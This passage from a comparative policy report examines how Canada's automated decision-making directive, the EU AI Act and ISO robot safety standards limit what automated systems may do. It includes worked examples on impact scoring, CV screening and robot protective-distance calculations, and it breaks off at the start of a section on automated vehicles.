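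The 2023 text requires "specific human intervention points" in the process, but does not require the software to be technically unable to issue a decision by itself. The draft adds that people must review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness and be able to override it. An official who clicks "approve" on every recommendation would formally satisfy the rule. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* (Bitar, Hall and Deshaies) warns that automation bias, the tendency to treat a computer's output as objective, could undermine the human check.

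The rule also does not address harms that arise before the final decision. The immigration department uses a system separate from Chinook to sort visitor visa applications by risk and prioritize them for processing. Das, Ahmed and colleagues compared the department's impact assessment of this system with applicants' discussions on Reddit. They found that applicants experienced waiting and uncertainty as serious consequences, which the assessment did not adequately capture. Applicants with problems are probably more likely to post about their visas, so the comparison cannot show how common such harm is. It does show how a system could affect people's plans and families through the order in which it queues applications, even if an officer signs every decision.

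Systems at the lower levels face fewer restrictions. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps with the employment insurance workload lists a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, on an older version of the form. That made the tool Level I, so it could make decisions without direct human involvement, and the department did not have to tell claimants about it. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) reports, from the government's description, that the tool finds cases in which recalculating a claim would change nothing. The stakes are lower than in deciding a whole claim, but a mistake could still deny someone a recalculation they were due.

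The government has also considered limits that would apply whatever a system's score and however many mitigation points a department had earned. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), officials proposed listing unacceptable uses in a related directive. Their examples included inferring emotions to judge someone's skills without human oversight, and taking police action against a person based only on a predicted crime score.

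### When nobody knows the answer

Departments first complete the form at the start of the design phase, when they may not yet know much about the system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells them, as it did in 2024, to choose the lowest-scoring option if they do not know an answer. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for the risk questions it makes a system look safer when the department knows less about it. New South Wales's 2022 framework treated an unanswered question as a midrange risk.

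Suppose the assistant would score 95 if its developers could answer every question, but they cannot yet answer those that account for 11 of the points. They choose the lowest options, each worth zero points, and the raw score falls to 84, which is 49.7 percent, or Level II. The assistant may then make decisions on its own even if the department has no safeguards.

The department must complete the form again before launch, when it should know more, and a peer reviewer should catch answers that the evidence contradicts. But Level I projects get no peer review, so if unknown answers move a project from Level II to Level I, it also loses the outside reviewer who was most likely to notice the problem.

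If departments chose the highest-scoring option instead, many harmless projects would start at Level III or IV, and departments would plan for approvals and reviews they later didn't need. The lenient rule is therefore easier to defend for the first assessment than for the one before launch, when an unanswered risk question is itself a warning sign. The Secretariat gives the same instruction for both assessments.

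### Why the level stays the same between assessments

After launch, a department must review the assessment on a schedule it sets itself and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that are at Level III or IV, affect many people or operate in fast-changing conditions. Upgrading the system's analysis or using it on a new group of people calls for a new assessment, but security patches and retraining that leaves the model's capabilities much the same do not.

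Only a new assessment can change a system's level. Carrying out the measures that a level requires does not lower it, so a department cannot have a Level III system peer reviewed and then call it Level II. The fixed level also helps officials plan, because they know whether they need enough caseworkers to decide every claim. If the level changed with each week's error rate, they could be left short of staff without warning.

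The drawback is that the limit does not depend on current risk. If the assistant began to refuse valid claims, a Level II rating would still let it decide alone. The department would have to monitor the results, and the 2024 draft also requires it to record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and to correct the problems they reveal. These duties all fall on people. The directive sets no error rate at which the system loses the power to decide, and no fallback state for a system that is working badly. The 2023 text requires continuity plans at Levels III and IV, but only for times when the system is unavailable. The draft drops this requirement because the government's security policy already covers it.

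AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls for continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The group compares the safeguards it wants with those in nuclear power and aviation. These requirements would be a heavy burden for a tool that sorts routine claims, but they make more sense for the Level IV systems that already need the Treasury Board's approval.

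### How many systems have an assessment

Departments had published five assessments by the third review, which held its consultations in 2022. Bitar and colleagues attribute the low number to the April 2020 cut-off and the demands of the pandemic, and suggest that many institutions may not have known about the directive. The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 by August 2024. At least seven of these probably came from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, which had reported seven to parliament (*CIMM*, 2023). The Government of Canada has since added others to its open data portal, including one in August 2025 for facial recognition in the passport program.

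The government published its first register of federal AI systems in November 2025. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) reports over 400 systems in 42 institutions, and Das, Tessono and colleagues analysed all 409 entries. The 22 assessments would cover about one in twenty of these systems, but that share is a poor measure of compliance because the two counts have different dates and the register includes many systems that need no assessment.

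According to *Bureaucratic Silences*, 44 percent of the systems on the register were still in development and 39 percent, or about 160, were in production. About 21 percent used personal information. The register also covers the Canada Revenue Agency, which the directive does not bind, and tools such as chatbots that help people find information on government websites. Departments use 86 percent of the systems internally, but not all of these are exempt. Software that scores a parcel or an applicant for an officer is internal, yet it can influence an administrative decision. The directive has also covered decisions about federal employees since 2023.

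One entry on the register shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether a system needs an assessment. The border agency's name-matching tool, SSAName3, helps to flag high-risk travellers and goods, and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system on the register. The scope guide lists "data matching and fuzzy matching" for officers among the covered activities. But whether the tool needs an assessment also depends on when the agency acquired it, how much it has changed since and whether it counts as a national security system.

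Linking the register to the assessments would answer many of these questions. Scassa recommends this link in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, and notes that the assessments are meant to be on the government's portal, "and some are". The register fields that Das, Tessono and colleagues describe do not include an impact level, so readers cannot use them to count the systems that may decide alone or those that must wait for a person. The register is also not an independent check on missing assessments, because officials compiled it partly from the published ones, along with access-to-information requests and answers to parliament. In 2025 a Treasury Board official told reporters that there was no "full and complete list" of AI in the federal government (Global News, 2025).

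Enforcement has been light. The possible consequences of breaking the directive range from extra training to financial penalties for individuals, but Bitar and colleagues wrote that the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action. They also found that the directive did not say when a peer review should happen or require departments to publish anything about it. The 2023 amendment required departments to publish both the review and the assessment before launch. In the fourth review, officials proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve a summary of how each system meets the directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch. They also proposed that the Secretariat publish a yearly overview.

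A published assessment may still contain little explanation. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined one for a tool that reads employee reviews and found yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes were very high, with no room to say why the system might cause harm. The June 2025 update to the form added more detailed questions and more space for explanations. The register is similarly weak on the human final decision. Das, Tessono and colleagues found that its entries rarely describe how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures, and give little insight into how officers step in when the system falls short. Between January and March 2026, the government consulted the public on improving the register. It planned to report on the responses that autumn, according to its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

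## The EU AI Act: banned practices and duties for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act puts bans and procedures in different tiers, whereas Canada's directive adds its behavioural limit to the procedures at the same levels. The Act forbids nine practices in its top tier, such as rating people on their social behaviour and then treating them worse in unrelated settings. A high-risk system is allowed once the companies that make and use it have completed a long series of steps. General-purpose AI models have separate rules, with a code of practice and supervision by the European Commission.

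Eight of the nine bans have applied since February 2025. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties, which now start in December 2027 at the earliest.

### What the Act bans

*Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) recounts how the list of bans grew as the law went through the EU's institutions. The Commission's proposal covered manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, certain kinds of social scoring and certain uses of live biometric identification by police. The 2024 law also bans predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime, building face databases by scraping images from the internet, inferring emotions at work or in schools, and using biometric data to deduce traits such as race or political opinion. Violations carry fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

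Some of these bans apply whatever safeguards a company adds. An employer may not use software to infer boredom from workers' faces, except for medical or safety reasons, even if the software is accurate and committees have approved it. Other bans depend on the facts of the case. Manipulation is illegal only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and police may use crime-prediction software to support an officer's assessment that already rests on verifiable facts. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* therefore advises assessing each case individually.

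The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties and added the ninth ban, which applies from 2 December 2026. The ban covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent. A provider, meaning the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, may not sell a system meant for this. It also may not sell a general image generator that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its output, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without major technical changes.

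This is close to a pure behavioural limit, because an inspector can test it by trying to make the generator break it. But a single failure would not prove a breach, since the safeguards only have to be reasonable for the system in question.

Regulators had announced no enforcement action by early 2026, a year after the first bans took effect, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Companies may have dropped the banned products, or regulators may not have looked very hard for violations. Authorities could enforce the bans only from August 2025, and several authorities in each country may share the job.

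### Live face recognition by police

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing the faces in a camera's view with a database. The Act bans police from doing this in real time in public places, except for three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to life or safety, or a terrorist attack, if the threat of one is genuine and either present or foreseeable
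- finding a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even for a permitted purpose, police may use the software only if the member state has passed a law that allows such use and the police force has assessed the effect on fundamental rights and registered the system in an EU database. A judge or an independent authority must authorise each use in advance and confine it to the time, area and people strictly necessary. Police may use the software only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for, so they can't use it to identify everyone in a crowd.

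Suppose police learn on a Saturday morning that a known man plans to attack a railway station that day. Because the case is urgent, they may switch on face recognition at 10:00 without a judge's authorisation, provided they request it without undue delay, and by 10:00 on Sunday at the latest. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. Article 5 sets no deadline for the judge's decision, so police could use face recognition for more than a day before anyone outside the force has ruled on it.

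Police may use the system only if the threat or another listed purpose is present and, outside an emergency, a judge has approved the use. Before each use, they must also consider how serious, probable and widespread the harm would be if they did not use the system. The Act's general definition of risk uses much the same factors, but here police apply them to one situation instead of a type of product. No sensor measures the threat, and the word "foreseeable" leaves room for one that is still some way off. The fallback state is to stop using the system and delete the data, but officers have to do this themselves because the software would keep working after the danger had passed.

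The Act also prohibits anyone from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the software's output. If 100,000 people pass through the station and the software wrongly matches one in 10,000, it will flag about ten innocent people and at most one attacker. For remote identification in general, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police.

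Member states must report each year how many requests for authorisation their judges and authorities decided and the outcomes, which could eventually show whether judges ever refuse a request.

### A CV-screening tool enters the high-risk tier

Suppose a company sells employers a tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 on how well they would do the job, and rejects everyone below 60. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example. The tool is therefore high-risk unless an exemption applies. (A second route into the tier, through Annex I, covers AI in products such as medical devices that already need an outside safety assessment.)

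The exemption covers listed systems that pose no significant risk and meet one of the four conditions in the European Commission's *Article 6*. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A program that only copies names, degrees and dates from CVs into a table might qualify. The law firm Freshfields, describing the Commission's draft guidelines, gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task.

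The scoring tool can't use the exemption, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing someone's data to evaluate personal aspects of them, including to predict their performance at work. The vendor might try to sell the data extraction and the scoring as two products, as critics of risk tiers have warned. Freshfields reports that under the draft guidelines, a component can stay outside the tier only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

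An employer could also rank the CVs with a general-purpose chatbot instead of the tool. Under Article 25, an employer that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose can itself become the provider and take on the provider's duties. The chatbot's maker must normally hand over documentation to the employer, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

### The duties, one by one

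The employer is a deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses a system. This is what the vendor and the employer have to do before and during use, and what each duty changes for an applicant:

| Duty | What the vendor or employer must do | Does it change what the tool may do to an applicant? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The vendor identifies foreseeable harms, reduces them and tests the tool against measures it has fixed in advance | Indirectly, if the vendor removes or alters a function |
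| Data governance (Article 10) | The vendor checks that its data are relevant and representative, and looks for bias | Indirectly, because better data may change the scores |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | The vendor describes the tool and shows how it meets the rules | No |
| Logging (Article 12) | The vendor builds in automatic records; both companies keep those they control for at least six months | No |
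| Instructions (Article 13) | The vendor tells employers how accurate the tool is and where it fails | No |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | The vendor makes it possible to override a score or stop the tool; the employer assigns a trained person | Only if that person steps in |
| Accuracy and security (Article 15) | The vendor reaches an "appropriate" level and declares its accuracy | Indirectly, but the Act sets no maximum error rate |
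| Quality management (Article 17) | The vendor writes down its procedures for design, testing and compliance | No |
| Conformity assessment and registration (Articles 43 and 49) | The vendor checks its own compliance, signs a declaration and registers the tool | It decides whether the tool may go on sale |
| Notice and explanation (Articles 26 and 86) | The employer tells applicants about the tool and, on request, explains its role in an adverse decision | No, though it helps them to challenge a rejection |

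None of these duties forbids the tool from rejecting an applicant on its own. Article 14 comes closest because it requires a way to stop the tool in a safe state, but a person has to decide to use it. A recruiter who watches 400 rejections go out in an afternoon without intervening could still meet the letter of the rule. In Canada, a Level III system could not make any of those decisions.

A different EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, does restrict the tool. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them significantly, with exceptions such as explicit consent. An employer that wants to reject applicants automatically has to fit within one of those exceptions or meaningfully involve a person in the decision.

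The Act would prohibit the vendor from adding a video interview that infers from applicants' faces whether they are nervous. Its ban on inferring emotions in the workplace also covers recruitment, according to the Commission's non-binding guidelines. Documenting, testing and registering the interview module as carefully as the CV scorer would not make it legal.

The procedures may still make the tool fairer. A vendor that has to look for bias may find that its tool gives lower scores to women who took time off to raise children, and correct this before the tool goes on sale. Checking for ethnic bias is harder because the vendor usually doesn't know applicants' ethnicity. The Act lets providers process such sensitive data for this purpose under strict conditions, and the 2026 law extends the permission to employers.

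The duties' effect depends on how well companies carry them out, and no outside body has to check a vendor's assessment of a recruitment tool before it is sold. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers and deployers of potentially high-risk systems and found that none assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mostly at data protection, technical faults and business or legal risks. The interviews took place before the duties applied, so companies may behave differently under the law. Public employers, such as city councils, will also have to assess a recruitment tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it, but most private employers will not.

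### When the risk changes after sale

Suppose an employer discovers that, since the last update, its hiring tool has rejected applicants over 55 twice as often as younger ones with similar records. The employer must inform the vendor and the authorities and suspend its use of the tool. Age discrimination in hiring breaches EU law, so this would probably count as a serious incident, which the vendor must report within 15 days of learning of it. The vendor must also immediately correct the tool, disable it, withdraw it from sale or recall it.

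If the authority finds that the tool breaks the rules, it can order the vendor to take corrective action and give it up to 15 working days to do so. If the vendor does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the tool's sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can also order changes to a system that follows the rules but is still dangerous.

The authority can use these powers to impose a behavioural limit in response to current risk, but only after somebody notices the harm and acts. The two deadlines add up to about five weeks, during which an employer with 1,000 applications a week would screen about 5,000 people, and the authority's evaluation takes further time. The duties to suspend and correct at once are meant to prevent this, but they have no numerical threshold, and an employer that never compares rejection rates by age may never see a reason to suspend the tool. The vendor must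 collect data on how the tool performs after sale, under a monitoring plan that it writes itself.

A tool needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the vendor did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the tool's purpose. A tool that keeps learning can therefore change a good deal without a new assessment, as long as the vendor described the changes beforehand.

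### How reliably companies classify their systems

Between summer 2024 and early 2025, FRA interviewed people who develop, sell or use AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. It had chosen systems that its own review suggested could be high-risk. Some interviewees disagreed or weren't sure, and some believed the exemption covered their system. People discussing the same system sometimes classified it differently.

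Interviews like these show that informed people disagree, but not how often, and many of the interviewees were still waiting for guidance. The European Commission was due to provide it by 2 February 2026, but published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation that May. The two raters who often disagreed in New South Wales were applying a different test, so their results can't be used as an error rate under the Act.

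A wrong classification matters most when it removes a system from the high-risk tier. FRA gives the example of software that assesses an asylum seeker's language to help establish their country of origin. A provider might call this preparatory work, but if the software is wrong and no official corrects it, the person could lose the chance of asylum. Other systems may fall outside the Act altogether because they don't meet its definition of AI. FRA is concerned about simple statistical methods such as logistic regression, which can discriminate as complex models can. This fits the finding from New South Wales that many potentially risky government systems fall outside the EU's definition.

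The provider decides whether the exemption applies, and must document its reasons and register the system. An authority that disagrees can demand full compliance, and can fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The 2026 law kept the registration requirement but removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the entry. Researchers will be able to count the exemptions and see which condition each provider relied on, but they would need the unpublished assessment to judge whether the provider was right. The public will see even less about systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control.

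### Lists of uses or measured risk

Critics object that the tiers are based on lists of uses rather than measured risk. Gasiola and colleagues write that the EU's lawmakers based the tiers on an abstract assessment, and that nobody has presented a specific method for calculating risk, from the first impact assessment to the recent guidelines. The results can look arbitrary. A system that scores job applicants is high-risk whether a bakery uses it for six applicants a year or a multinational uses it for half a million. Annex III covers pricing for life and health insurance but not for home insurance, even if the software makes cover unaffordable for a whole neighbourhood.

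The Act makes the duties somewhat heavier or lighter within the high-risk tier, but not always according to risk. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and the 2026 law extended this option to somewhat larger companies. A start-up with ten staff could therefore use the simplified form for a tool that screens half a million people.

Defenders reply that a list gives legal certainty. The vendor of the CV tool can read Annex III before writing any code and know that it will face the high-risk duties. An official can check the classification without estimating a probability, and the vendor can't get a lower risk tier by not collecting data on wrongful rejections. The Commission can also add uses in the areas already listed if they pose at least as much risk as the existing ones.

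For clear cases such as the CV scorer, the defenders are right. Measured risk would be a poor substitute because nobody has error rates for a product that has not yet been sold. Their argument is weaker for the exemption, which requires the provider to judge whether a risk is significant. The interviewees FRA quotes disagreed partly over that judgment. FRA recommends reading the exemption narrowly and wants the Commission to consider deleting conditions that providers interpret too broadly. These changes would make the tier more predictable, but they would also subject more harmless tools to the full set of duties.

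### The dates after the 2026 delay

The European Union postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards that companies need were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The main dates are now:

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
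| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She argues that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. By contrast, FRA warned before the EU adopted the delay that changes to the Act should not put fundamental rights at risk.

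Systems already on the market are exempt for longer. If the vendor sells the first copy of its CV tool on 1 December 2027, it may keep selling the same version to private employers indefinitely without meeting the high-risk duties, which apply only once it significantly changes the design. This gives the vendor a reason to put off major improvements, including some that would make the tool fairer, although software companies usually can't go long without changing a product. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, and the bans have no exemption for existing systems.

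The 2026 law also removes machinery from the Act's direct scope. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

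## Industrial robots that slow down when a person comes near

One machinery safety rule older than the AI Act limits what a machine may do according to the risk at that moment. Under speed and separation monitoring, an industrial robot may move fast while people are far away. As someone approaches, it has to slow down or stop, so that it is still before they can touch it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) described the method in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. In 2025 it moved most of that document into ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots.

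The rule applies whether or not AI steers the robot. An arm that repeats a fixed path and an arm that chooses its movements with a neural network must keep the same distance if they move and stop in the same way. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the standard formula to a robot, partly controlled by neural networks, that solders cables onto electric motors.

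ISO standards are voluntary, but companies use them to show that they comply with machinery law. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 named the method without explaining how to carry it out. The 2025 edition puts the distance formula in a binding annex.

### The protective distance

The protective separation distance is the shortest distance the rule allows between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) and *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* both give it as a sum of six terms, taken from ISO/TS 15066. If the person and the robot each move at a constant speed until the robot brakes, the sum is:

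S<sub>p</sub> = v<sub>h</sub> × (T<sub>r</sub> + T<sub>s</sub>) + v<sub>r</sub> × T<sub>r</sub> + S<sub>s</sub> + C + Z<sub>d</sub> + Z<sub>r</sub>

- v<sub>h</sub> × (T<sub>r</sub> + T<sub>s</sub>) is the distance the person can cover, at speed v<sub>h</sub>, during the robot's reaction time T<sub>r</sub> and its stopping time T<sub>s</sub>.
- v<sub>r</sub> × T<sub>r</sub> is how far the robot travels, at speed v<sub>r</sub>, before it starts to brake.
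- S<sub>s</sub> is how far it travels while braking.
- C is the intrusion allowance, for the distance a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Z<sub>d</sub> and Z<sub>r</sub> allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If no sensor measures the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. Bricher and Müller (2025) add in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* that the assumed speed rises to 2.0 metres per second when the person is less than half a metre away.

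Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that is moving towards them at 1.0 m/s. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, and covers 0.15 m while braking. The three allowances add up to 0.2 m. The table also shows the same arm at 0.25 m/s, assuming it brakes at the same steady rate and so stops in a quarter of the time and a sixteenth of the distance.

| Part of the sum | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
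|---|---|---|
| Distance the person can cover | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.075) = 0.28 m |
| Arm's travel while it reacts | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 m |
| Arm's travel while it stops | 0.15 m | 0.009 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Protective distance | 1.09 m | 0.51 m |

When a person is 0.8 m away, the arm may not move at 1.0 m/s but may keep working at 0.25 m/s. Most of the gain comes from the shorter stopping time, because the person covers less ground before the arm stops. If the arm still needed 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m to stop at the lower speed, the protective distance would be just over 1 m and slowing down would achieve very little. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* notes that stopping times fall sharply at lower speeds, which helps when somebody is only passing by.

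A controller can also solve the sum for the robot's speed, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does, to find the fastest speed allowed at the current distance S. If a is the rate at which the arm brakes and A is the total of the allowances, then:

v<sub>max</sub> = √(v<sub>h</sub>² + (a × T<sub>r</sub>)² + 2a × (S − A)) − a × T<sub>r</sub> − v<sub>h</sub>

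The example arm brakes at 3.33 m/s², so with a person 0.8 m away it may move at up to 0.65 m/s. The calculation assumes a higher walking speed for someone within half a metre, so the arm must be still by the time they are 0.4 m away. If people need to work closer than that to a moving arm, engineers have to use power and force limiting instead, which permits contact but keeps it too gentle to injure.

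This limit depends on current risk, but the formula covers only part of it. The formula leaves out the probability that the person will walk into the arm, because engineers assume the person is heading straight for it. The arm therefore slows down for many people who were never going to touch it. The formula also leaves out how severe an injury would be, so a padded gripper and a blade need the same distance if they move and stop in the same way.

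### Fixed zones and calculated limits

Many working robots use a simpler version of the rule. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells (a robot's work area and its equipment) in which a laser scanner monitors two fields around the robot. Engineers fix the inner field when they commission the cell. The robot stops if someone enters the inner field and runs at full speed if the outer field is clear. Between the two boundaries, its speed increases linearly with the person's distance. If the example arm stopped at 0.5 m and reached full speed at 1.09 m, it would move at 0.51 m/s with a person 0.8 m away, although the formula would permit 0.65 m/s. The linear rule makes the robot somewhat slower but is easier for a safety assessor to understand.

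Kim and colleagues estimated how different safety rules would affect production time at a motor factory in Pohang, South Korea. Their two-armed robot worked without a fence, and an operator came every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts and take away finished motors. The team recorded the robot's movements and the laser scanner's data while the robot made ten motors with workers present. They then replayed the recording on a computer under each rule and compared the production time with that of a robot that never slowed down for people.

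| Safety rule | Extra production time |
|---|---|
| Stop at once if the scanner detects anything within a fixed 0.2 m margin around the table | 23% |
| Stop if anything enters zones around the arms, recalculated from the formula ten times a second | 11% |
| Stop if a neural network detects something in a fixed inner zone; slow to 70% of normal speed if it is only in a fixed outer zone | 9% |

Calculated zones caused about half as much delay as the immediate stop, but fixed zones with a slow-down stage caused slightly less delay than that, so lost time can be recovered without continuous calculation. Part of the improvement probably came from better detection, since the team found that simple distance rules gave many false alarms in the cluttered workspace. The evidence is also limited, because ten motors represent only about half an hour of work and people in a recording cannot react to a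 robot that behaves differently.

The replay measured time, not the risk of injury. To assess safety, Kim and colleagues calculated how much energy the faster arm could carry into a collision at its reduced speed. They got 0.295 joules, which is below the limits they used for a hand (0.49) and the chest (1.60) but nearly three times the limit for the face (0.11). They considered a blow to the face unlikely because the arms work between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor, but a worker bending down to pick up a dropped cable could bring their face to that height. Slowing the arm to about 43 percent of normal speed instead of 70 would also meet the face limit, but would add more production time.

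Bricher and Müller tested a finer speed limit on a KUKA robot arm that drove screws. A depth camera and neural networks located individual body parts, and the arm slowed enough that hitting the nearest one would stay within the force and pressure limits. Because it slowed without stopping, they left the stopping distance out of their calculation. The arm finished its task up to 15 percent faster than with conventional safety equipment. But they tested only one task with few people, and they describe the system as an uncertified feasibility study.

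In *A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics* (2025), a robot that stopped immediately whenever a person came near kept 61.8 percent of its normal output and avoided 98 percent of collisions. Slowing down in an outer zone raised the output. If the 98 percent figure meant one failure in every fifty approaches, a robot that people approached as often as the one in Pohang would still fail about once every shift and a half.

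### What the limit depends on

The calculation protects only people whom the sensors detect. AI matters more in detection than in steering, because if a neural network fails to recognise a crouching worker, the arm keeps running at full speed. Conventional laser scanners avoid that mistake by treating every object as a possible person, but the robot also slows down for a passing cart. Kim and colleagues call their monitor a research prototype and say that certification would require more rigorous validation.

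Sensors also have to be fast. Bricher and Müller measured the delay by flashing a light bulb in front of the camera and timing how long the arm took to slow down. The delay was longest when the flash came just after the camera had taken a picture, because the system then had to go through most of its processing twice. Engineers have to use the worst-case delay, not the average, when they calculate the protective distance. In the worked example, doubling the reaction time to 0.2 seconds would increase that distance from 1.09 to 1.35 m.

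The assumed walking speed is another weak point. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, criticise standard systems for assuming that people move at constant speed, which makes robots stop unnecessarily. They use a person's measured acceleration to predict how close the person will get while the robot brakes. An assumed speed can also be too low. The example arm would need 1.65 m of separation from someone running towards it at 3 m/s, but a controller that assumed walking speed would allow only 1.09 m.

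The stopping figures used to calculate a protective distance also need care. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a protective distance of 0.236 m for a UR10e, a common industrial arm, before adding the allowances for intrusion and for the person's position. It assumes the arm is moving at 5 m/s and stops in 0.1 seconds over 50 mm. An arm braking steadily from that speed would travel 250 mm in 0.1 seconds, which would increase the protective distance to about 0.44 m. The published stopping figures would fit an arm that began braking at 1 m/s.

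Finally, the fallback state has to be safe. Stopping usually works for a robot arm because a stationary arm can't run into anybody, whereas stopping the benefits assistant would leave families waiting for money. But an arm can stop while it is pinning someone against a table, a soldering iron stays hot, and a gripper that loses power may drop its load. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the part of ISO 10218 on installing robots, therefore has separate clauses on trapping, power loss and moving a robot without its motors. It also has one on unexpected restarts, since a person the sensors no longer detect may still be beside the arm when it starts moving again.

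### The procedures that produce the numbers

ISO 10218 sets procedural requirements for establishing every number in the sum before the robot starts work. The integrator, the company that installs the robot, must carry out a risk assessment. The 2025 edition lists 22 kinds of task to consider (up from 10), including commissioning, software changes and disposal. Integrators must also verify the safety settings, protect them against unauthorised changes and state the robot's stopping distances in its handbook. Another binding annex sets minimum reliability levels for safety functions.

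The risk assessment covers the whole installation, because the same arm can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. ISO contrasts a robot handling a hot metal bolt with one handling a box of paper tissues. The standard therefore no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", and integrators can validate only a particular application as safe for working alongside people. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* also treats risk assessment as specific to each installation, even when many of the hazards recur.

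These procedures can also keep the limit cruder than necessary. In the cells described in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, each new set of zones has to go through acceptance testing, which is a reason to keep the old ones even if they waste time. In *Enhancing fluency and productivity in human-robot collaboration*, Scalera, Giusti and colleagues (2022) instead resize the zones while the robot works, using its minimum stopping time. This avoids designing a new shape for each situation, but an assessor then has to check the software and all its inputs, which is harder than checking two boundaries on a floor plan. Hartmann and colleagues expect the 2025 requirements to raise engineering costs even for simple installations, and possibly to discourage some companies from letting robots and people share a space.

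A calculated limit can also go out of date. Suppose the factory fits the example arm with a heavier tool, so that it now takes 0.5 seconds and 0.25 m to stop from 1.0 m/s. The protective distance should now be 1.51 m, but the controller will keep using 1.09 m until someone remeasures the stopping time and changes the setting.

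## Automated vehicles: limits on when, where and how fast they may drive

A factory robot works in one assessed cell, but an automated car may meet fog, roadworks or a police officer directing traffic. Rules for these vehicles therefore begin by limiting the conditions in which the software may drive, such as road types, speeds and weather. The permitted conditions make up the system's operational design domain. If the vehicle can't continue and nobody takes over, it must reach a minimal risk condition, usually a standstill out of the way of traffic.

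Suppose a company limits its system to motorways, dry weather and speeds up to 100 km/h. The car can check the road on a digital map and the speed on its own instruments, but it needs sensors to recognise rain. If the sensors miss the rain, the car will keep driving outside its domain with no sign that anything is wrong.

### One lane, with a driver in reserve

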